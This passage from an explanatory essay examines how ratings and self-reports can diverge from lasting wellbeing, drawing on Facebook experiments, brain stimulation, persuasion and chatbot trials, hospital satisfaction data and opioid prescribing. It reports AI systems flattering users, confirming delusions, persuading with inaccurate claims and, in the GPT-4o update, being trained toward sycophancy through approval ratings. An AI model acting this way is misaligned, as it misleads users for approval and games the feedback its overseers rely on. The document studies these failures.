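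### Emotional words in a social media feed

An experiment at Facebook had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week. They randomly withheld some of friends' posts that contained positive words from one group, and some that contained negative words from another. Each group had its own control group.

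Users who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and users who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest change was about one fewer positive word per 1,000. The averages of the two groups differed by about 0.02 standard deviations, or a fiftieth of the usual spread between users. With so many participants, even a difference that small is statistically significant.

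Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotional states had passed from one user to another, but they counted words and did not ask users how they felt. A user whose friends have stopped posting about their holidays may hold back a cheerful post out of tact, while feeling just as cheerful. The Society Pages, a sociology website, argues that Facebook's design mattered far more than the mood of the feed, because users had a button for liking a post but no simple way to respond to bad news. So even an accurate count of positive words would partly reflect what the site made easy to express.

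Rain provides a less artificial test, since it falls on some users and not on their friends elsewhere. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used data from millions of Facebook users and found that rainfall changed the emotional content of people's posts and of posts by their friends in other cities where it was dry. This is better evidence that expressed emotion spreads, but it, too, is based on the words people posted.

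The researchers argued that their tiny effect mattered because, across all of Facebook, it could amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional posts a day. The same arithmetic applies to any system with very many users. The experiment withheld posts at random within each category, so its result is weak evidence of what a system could achieve if it learned which posts affected which users.

### Stimulating the brain

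Deep brain stimulation changes mood without words. Surgeons place electrodes in a patient's brain and connect them to a battery-powered device, usually to treat Parkinson's disease but sometimes severe psychiatric illness. In some psychiatric patients, the electrodes lie in or near the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward.

In 2011 Haq and colleagues described six patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose electrodes they had tested during surgery. Stimulation made five of the six smile at least once, and at higher voltages some of the smiles turned into natural laughter. The patients' mood rose too, so these were not the paralysed smiles of Bostrom's thought experiment. Higher voltage went with better mood at the sites where stimulation produced smiles, but tended to go with worse mood at the other sites.

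The patients who had laughed in more of the tests also had a greater reduction in symptoms two years later, so an indicator can still be informative when someone produces it by direct intervention. The laughter was probably a sign that an electrode was in a useful place, in which case inducing more of it by other means would not have helped. With only six patients, though, the association is weak evidence.

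*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses how much a doctor should raise a patient's mood, using the case of a German man who received stimulation of the nucleus accumbens for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. While his doctor adjusted the device, the man rated his happiness and anxiety at different voltages. Higher settings made him happier, but he found the strongest too much, and they settled on a lower one. He later asked the doctor to turn it up so that he could feel a little happier, and the doctor refused.

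A simple hedonist would ask why, since the man probably rated his feelings accurately. The doctor could reply that the treatment was meant to relieve an illness, and that a mood that no longer responds to events may lead a person to make bad decisions. On a desire theory, the answer depends on whether the request came from the man's settled wishes or, as with Bob's taste for conspiracy theories, from the treatment.

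Case reports like these show that stimulation can raise a person's mood and rating within minutes while their work, health and friendships stay the same, but they can't be used to estimate how often stimulation raises mood or how long the effect lasts.

### Persuasion by AI

An ordinary assistant can't stimulate anyone's brain, but it can argue, and it might talk its user into lower standards and so cause a response shift. The best evidence on how persuasive AI systems are concerns politics and charity. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

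In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to former world debating champions, and the best of them could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement that each group produced, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

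| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per message on average and replied almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds.

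Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. This suggests that users would often fail to notice falsehoods that made their lives seem better.

But Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure wellbeing, and people may be harder to persuade about their own lives than about government policy, since a user knows more about their own marriage, for example, than a chatbot does. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. That difference is modest, and even the better-informed participants were not experts, so it gives only a rough idea of how much self-knowledge would protect people.

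The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. A developer who judged the two by users' ratings would prefer the AI, whether or not donors were later glad they had given.

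Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be chance. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

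A developer who asks for ratings straight after a conversation will therefore see persuasion at its strongest. Waiting a few months would remove most of the effect of a single conversation, while a repaired friendship might last. But an assistant that talks to its user every day could repeat the persuasion before each rating. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

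### A trial that measured the goal separately

Medicine offers a clearer test of what can happen when an intervention improves an indicator. People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting to save lives.

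The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested that expectation. The researchers first gave patients the drugs, and included in the main comparison those whose abnormal beats were suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to one of two of the drugs, encainide or flecainide, or to a matching placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

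If the extra beats had been only a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs had done nothing but suppress them, the death rate would not have changed. Because deaths more than doubled, the drugs must also have done harm in some other way. Cardiologists usually attribute the increase to more dangerous rhythms that the drugs can provoke. The extra beats really had become less frequent, and nobody had falsified a record, so an AI rewarded only on the heart trace would have had good reason to keep prescribing the drugs.

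The researchers discovered the harm because they counted deaths as well as heartbeats. Deaths are easy to record, and a drug cannot lower the count without preventing deaths. Wellbeing researchers seldom have a comparable measure and usually check one self-report against another, such as life satisfaction against mood. The same flattery could raise both. Records of health or income are harder to raise through flattery, but they cover only part of what makes a life go well.

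Gallup did not need a separate measure of wellbeing because it knew what it had changed. It had assigned the political questions at random, and being asked about voting does not change whether someone has a job. When users' ratings rise after an update, the developer may not know whether the update changed their lives, their moods or only the standards they use when rating.

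## Randomised trials of chatbots: momentary mood and lasting wellbeing

A developer whose users' ratings have risen can run a randomised trial to test whether its chatbot also improves their lasting wellbeing. Researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to no chatbot, and question them straight after a conversation and again weeks later. The immediate answers resemble the signals companies use to train their systems. The later answers come from questionnaires about loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. If the immediate answers improve but the later ones do not, a system rewarded for the immediate answers could score well without bringing its users any lasting benefit.

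### A model that behaves like a friend

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these trials. The researchers varied how hard Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's freely downloadable language model, tried to befriend people. At one extreme it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed interest in the user. At the other it was cold and formal.

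Kirk and colleagues controlled how friendly the model was with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations as it processed text. They found the vector by using pairs of replies, one friendly and one distant, and searching for numbers that made the friendly reply more likely and the distant one less likely. They then multiplied the vector by a number λ to set the strength of its effect. The trial used five versions of the model, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They preferred this method to written instructions because participants could have persuaded a model to abandon its instructions partway through a conversation.

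The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomised which version of the model each person used, whether the conversations covered emotional and personal topics or British government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

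The table compares people who had the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) with people who had the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). Points are out of 100.

| What participants reported | When | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | After each conversation | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | After each conversation | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | After each conversation | +0.2 points, which could be chance |
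| Their mood | After each emotional conversation | +2.5 points |
| Feeling connected to the model and understood by it | Weekly | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.0 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | End of the month | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | End of the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | End of the month | +0.04 standard deviations, which could be chance |

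In the first conversation, participants found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. They had tired a little of the friendlier versions and come to like the colder ones more. Companies usually collect preferences after single interactions, so they would have measured a lead close to 11 points.

People found the model most appealing at a friendliness of about λ = 0.5, and the most effusive version put them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models from various developers and estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their Llama at λ = 0.28. That is not far below the most appealing level, although the comparison relies on another AI system's scores.

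The vector changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5. Some of the extra appeal may therefore have come from agreement instead of friendliness, and the trial cannot separate the two.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, may crave cigarettes they no longer much enjoy.

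Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model, and wanting mainly by how sad they were when the week's conversations ended. Liking for the friendly versions declined over the month. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendly ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. They also felt less connected and understood as the weeks passed, so feeling better understood does not explain their growing attachment.

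To test attachment, the researchers also told each participant at the end that the servers would shut down, and offered a chance to say goodbye to the model. Saying goodbye took time and, because payment was fixed, earned participants nothing extra, but 44 per cent stayed to do it. Their odds of staying were about twice those of people who had had only one session, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random. People were about as likely to say goodbye to the cold versions as to the friendly ones, so the goodbyes are weak evidence about the effect of friendliness in particular.

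In 23 per cent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues call this a sign of dependency formation and estimate that one extra person would show it for every 23 who used a friendly version of the chatbot instead of a cold one. The estimate was one for every 11 when the friendly version also discussed emotional matters and the cold one discussed politics. But the classification depends only on whether each measure rose or fell, so it can include people whose feelings hardly changed. Sadness at the end of a month's conversations is also much less serious than addiction.

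Developers who treat repeated use as proof of benefit can be misled, because people can want something without liking it. People would keep taking Parfit's hypothetical addictive drug, for example, even though it gives no pleasure.

### Emotional and social health after a month

Kirk and colleagues measured lasting effects by giving participants four standard questionnaires before and after the month, covering depression and anxiety, loneliness, social connectedness and general wellbeing. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The friendly versions had no discernible effect on either score. For emotional health, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average difference between friendly and cold versions was probably very small.

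The results for mood were different. Participants who discussed emotional topics marked their mood on a grid immediately before and after each conversation, and those with a friendly version felt about 2.5 points better afterwards than those with a cold one. This benefit also shrank over the month, as mood after a friendly conversation fell by 0.12 points a session, or about 2.3 points in total, with no clear decline for the cold versions.

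The mood gain was real, and a hedonist would count it as an improvement in wellbeing. But if it lasted an hour, it would raise the day's average mood by only about 0.16 points, which might not show in the later questionnaires. The trial is consistent with a brief benefit too small to matter much over a month, and it doesn't show that the model tricked people into misreporting how they felt.

It also does not show that a month with a friendly model did harm. Four weeks may be too short for damage to friendships or sleep to build up, and participants talked to the model for only a few minutes a day. The slower questionnaires are also self-reports, so a response shift could hide a real effect or produce a false one.

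Discussing emotional matters for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing policy did, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional group was no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy group seemed slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken the place of something more useful rather than hurting anyone. That suggestion rests on the comparison with the single-session group, which was not randomised.

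Most of the trial's results compare people who used different kinds of AI model, so they give little information about whether a month with either kind is better than a month without one. Kirk and colleagues trained their steering vector on examples of friendly behaviour, without using anyone's mood or wellbeing scores. A system whose reward depended on mood might raise mood much further, and the effect on lasting wellbeing could then be quite different.

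### Companions and loneliness

AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, seem to make people less lonely in the short run. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024), participants talked to a companion every day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each session. Loneliness fell after every session, and the ratings taken afterwards were significantly lower than a control group's on four of the seven days.

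Those comparisons used answers people gave just after talking to the chatbot, when its effect would be strongest. Loneliness also declined gradually in the control group, so a study without a control group would have overestimated the chatbot's effect.

The measured benefit also depends on what the control group does. In one study covered by the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen peer. The peers had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

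In a longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks with either a companion chatbot or word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two. That could be a good sign if it led them to call a friend, but it could also reflect a need that the chatbot had left unmet.

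*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine conditions. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with life.

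After allowing for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that people were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so these changes could have come from the season or the holidays. The comparisons between conditions are stronger evidence. Users of either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than users of text, though the advantage faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot, so a developer who measured only one of these outcomes would have judged the topics differently from one who measured only the other.

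People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' starting levels. This finding is only a correlation because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship broke down during the month might have become lonelier and then turned to ChatGPT. The preregistered research questions in the companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concerned voice and topic rather than time spent. The average participant talked for only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a chatbot.

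### Chatbots that send people back to their lives

A chatbot can also improve measures of wellbeing that change more slowly when its makers design it for that purpose. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of the Flourish app with students. By the end, app users reported more positive feelings than a control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell in both groups during the semester, but faster among app users.

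The researchers suspect that the app worked partly by encouraging students to reach out to other people, for example by expressing gratitude. If so, it improved their circumstances, which in turn improved their answers. The trial did not isolate this effect, so the explanation is a guess. Still, the result counts against any general claim that chatbots can only produce passing moods.

Persuading people to act, however, isn't enough to improve their wellbeing. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their wellbeing. According to Popular Science's *Stop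 asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about wellbeing right after the conversation and again two weeks later. The article also reports that about 60 per cent of people followed the advice even on severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

A company could easily mistake that uptake for success, since people rarely follow advice they think is bad. But one conversation is a much smaller intervention than six weeks with an app, and the benefits of a good career decision could take longer than two weeks to appear.

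### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also test a chatbot's effects by taking it away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of popular assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages. Most participants (84 per cent) named productivity as their most frequent use of AI.

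Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, a small effect. The fourteen-day group also reported more meetings in person and more support from others, and their working time did not change detectably. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

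Zhao and colleagues think that AI assistants displace small exchanges between people. In written answers, about 8 per cent of the fourteen-day group described asking other people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning a relative may well give the answer a thumbs-up, because the rating doesn't cover the missed phone call. If they are right, an assistant's ratings could rise while its users' contact with other people falls, even if it doesn't flatter or deceive anyone.

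Yet the fourteen-day group showed no significant change in emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. If Zhao and colleagues had measured only those, they would have concluded that giving up AI made no difference. The slower measures can diverge from each other as well as from the quick ones, so it is risky for a developer to target just one.

Several features of the trial could have affected the result:

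- Participants knew how long they had to abstain, and those in the fourteen-day group may have expected to become more sociable or felt that they ought to say so.
- The fourteen-day group could earn a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. Perhaps for that reason, 86 per cent of them completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the others. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the difference and got similar estimates, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers.
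- Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it most may not have taken part.

The trial also shows why self-reports need checking. Two weeks after it ended, the fourteen-day group said they were using AI considerably less than the one-day group. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in recorded use was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants may have reported their loneliness more accurately than their AI use, but Zhao and colleagues had no records to check the loneliness reports against.

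### Flattery and the willingness to make amends

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when an assistant takes the user's side in a dispute, such as a falling-out with a friend. They first tested 11 language models, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by the forum's community to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

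Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that an online community had decided against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The table shows the effect of endorsement relative to criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

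| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would return to it. These measures resemble the approval ratings that companies collect in real use. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward flattery, which left participants less inclined to apologise.

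In the second experiment, participants trusted the flattering reply less when the researchers attributed it to an AI, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much. Many participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be why they made people less willing to make amends.

Willingness to make amends is an intention, however, not a measure of wellbeing. Cheng and colleagues measured it within minutes of the conversation and did not follow people to see whether they apologised. Much of the benefit of an apology also goes to the other person, and someone who decides not to repair a friendship with a bully may be better off. A user who misses an old friend is probably less likely to reconcile if they are less willing to apologise, but this is an inference about one kind of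 case.

The experiments also lacked a neutral model, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval, so the figures compare praise with criticism. Part of the gap could have arisen because criticism made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed users for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their five studies included 3,075 people, and one lasted three weeks with a sample that matched the American census. By the end, users of a flattering AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When people could choose between AI styles, most chose the flattering one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice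 was better.

The fall in satisfaction has two possible explanations. Users' conversations with friends may have become worse, perhaps because users put less effort into them. Or the conversations may have stayed the same while users' standards rose, which would be a response shift, since few friends are as patient and agreeable as a flattering chatbot. A hedonist would count the disappointment as a loss in either case, but only the first explanation would mean that the friendships had deteriorated.

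## Records from AI services, hospitals and governments

People in chatbot trials know that researchers are studying them, and few trials last longer than about a month. Companies, hospitals and governments keep records of far more people over much longer periods, but they seldom assign people to groups at random. When these records link high ratings with bad outcomes, someone may have raised the ratings directly, only certain people may have answered, or something else may have affected both the ratings and the outcomes.

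### Conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. The team looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower the user:

- Reality distortion potential: the user could come away with false beliefs. In some severe cases, users believed that intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".
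- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is "toxic" and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote word for word.

Sharma and colleagues use the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user valued beforehand or did afterwards. One Claude model discarded plainly technical conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a moderate rating for a severe case as agreement.

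Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

Reality distortion, the most common severe kind, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

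Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018 per cent, users regretted something they had done on Claude's advice. Commonly, they had sent a message that Claude drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". These figures leave out anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. But a classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,500 could produce the entire second figure.

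In a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025, 79.8 per cent received a thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. It was also higher when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was below average only when there were signs that users had acted, or made value judgements, against their own values.

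That last difference comes partly from the method. The classifier identified distorted actions by looking for regret, and people who regret following advice are likely to rate it badly. The result for false beliefs is more troubling, because users who still believe a false story have no reason to complain about it. A developer who relied on thumbs ratings would therefore miss these delusions, even while learning about messages that users regretted.

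This study shows a correlation, without any intervention on the ratings, among people who chose to give one. They may have done so mainly after unusually good or bad conversations. Sharma and colleagues also could not learn how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. Someone in a crisis may be more likely both to ask for firm direction and to feel grateful for any reply.

The timing of the ratings could also explain part of the difference. The approval rate for all rated conversations rose from about 76 per cent in October 2024 to about 84 per cent a year later, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period. Conversations from the autumn of 2025 were therefore likely to have an approval rate above the 79.8 per cent average, whether or not the classifier had flagged them.

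Another test didn't depend on which users chose to rate replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts for 360 invented conversations in which an assistant might validate a delusion or take over a decision. Claude produced 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers scored them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't much change the share that were disempowering. So this preference model didn't discourage such replies, but it also didn't favour them as strongly as the raw thumbs ratings might suggest.

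In one of these conversations, a tired user who had not eaten all day asked the assistant to decide what to do next. The preference model scored a reply that told the user to stop and eat at 0.84, and a reply that gave much the same advice but left the choice to the user at −0.14. The researchers' grader classed the first reply as disempowering. Someone who counts autonomy as part of wellbeing might object to that reply, but a hedonist would probably see nothing wrong with telling a hungry person to eat. A high rate of disempowerment potential is therefore not the same as low wellbeing.

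### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI went beyond observing users' ratings and used them to reward one of its models. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

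Together, the changes made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives 5 points to an honest reply and 4 to a flattering one, so training favours the honest reply. If a second signal then adds 1 point for the honest reply and 3 for the flattering one, the totals become 6 and 7, and training favours flattery. This can happen even if the main signal stays as strong and accurate as before.

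Before the release, a few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those users over its testers and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the worst effects. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

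This record is stronger than the Claude ratings in one respect, because OpenAI changed the training signal and then saw the model's behaviour change. But it changed several things at once, so its account of the thumbs ratings' effect is an informed guess. It also published no measurements of users' wellbeing before and after the update. The episode is good evidence that early approval can mislead a developer about a model, but only indirect evidence that the update made anyone's life worse.

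In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, written just after the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This change should help with flattery that people tire of, as participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues partly tired of the friendlier chatbots. It would help less when a user still holds a false belief and is still pleased with the assistant that confirmed it. OpenAI also said it would block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests looked good.

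### Satisfied patients

Hospitals and doctors have had satisfaction scores for longer than AI companies have, and health records can show what happened to patients later. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed 51,946 American adults who had answered a national survey between 2000 and 2007. The patients said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the answers into one score and compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied.

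In the following year, the most satisfied patients spent 8.8 per cent more on health care in total and 9.1 per cent more on prescription drugs. Their odds of entering hospital were 12 per cent higher, although they were somewhat less likely to visit an emergency department. Among the 36,428 patients whose deaths the researchers could check, over an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied had a 26 per cent higher risk of dying. These figures allow for differences in age, income, insurance, smoking, reported health and earlier use of medical care.

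Doctors who give patients what they ask for could produce this pattern. Patients often request scans or drugs that will do them little good, and those who receive them tend to be more satisfied. Every unnecessary treatment carries some risk. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide services that do little good, such as advanced scans for recent back pain.

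But illness could explain the pattern, because seriously ill people may depend more on their doctors and appreciate them more. To test this, Fenton and colleagues left out patients who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases. The difference in death rates should have shrunk if illness fully explained it. Instead it rose to 44 per cent, although the two estimates are imprecise enough that the rise could be chance. The most satisfied patients also reported better health on average than the least satisfied.

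Those checks are useful but incomplete. For example, the study's list of eight chronic diseases did not include cancer, so a patient with cancer and one other condition who was full of praise for the hospital would have stayed in the analysis. In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) asked whether the result was spurious and suggested several methodological reasons why patients who report better experiences might also have higher costs and death rates.

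The study shows only a correlation, since nobody raised satisfaction in one group and compared it with a control group. The survey also didn't cover whether doctors granted requests. Being listened to carefully is unlikely to shorten people's lives, so any harm probably came from something that tends to accompany satisfaction.

Fenton and colleagues point out that doctors can refuse a request and still keep a patient satisfied if they take the patient's concerns seriously. This requires longer appointments, because explaining why a patient doesn't need a prescription takes more time than writing one. A doctor who has ten minutes per patient and gets a bonus for high satisfaction scores is in much the same position as the agent in the earlier worked example, which could raise a report with little effort by adding bias or with more effort by improving circumstances.

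### Did questions about pain encourage opioid prescribing?

In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced standards for managing pain because doctors had often failed to notice or treat it. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* explains that the standards also reflected a mistaken view of how addictive opioids were. Pain became known as the "fifth vital sign", alongside measurements such as temperature and blood pressure, although nurses can only learn about it by asking the patient.

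Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, later tied part of each hospital's payment to quality measures, including a survey of patients. According to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*, the survey had three questions about pain, covering whether patients had needed medicine for it, how often it was well controlled, and how often staff did everything they could to help. Critics feared that hospitals would try to raise their scores by prescribing more opioids, which were already killing many Americans through addiction and overdose.

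In interviews for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, several clinicians said that payment based on patient experience influenced inappropriate opioid use. One hospital doctor said that everyone tried to avoid a "not satisfied" on the pain question. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had told the government that publishing the pain scores might also contribute to opioid use, according to its *CMS removes pain management questions from HCAHPS survey* (2016). This suggests that reputation mattered as well as money.

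The payment scheme seems to have raised the pain scores. *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the summary of a study that compared changes at hospitals in the scheme with changes at similar hospitals outside it. Pain management was the only survey measure that improved in response to the payments. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute that a financial target changed patients' reported experience, because the comparison allows for trends that affected all hospitals. The study doesn't show whether staff gave more opioids, used other treatments or checked on patients more often.

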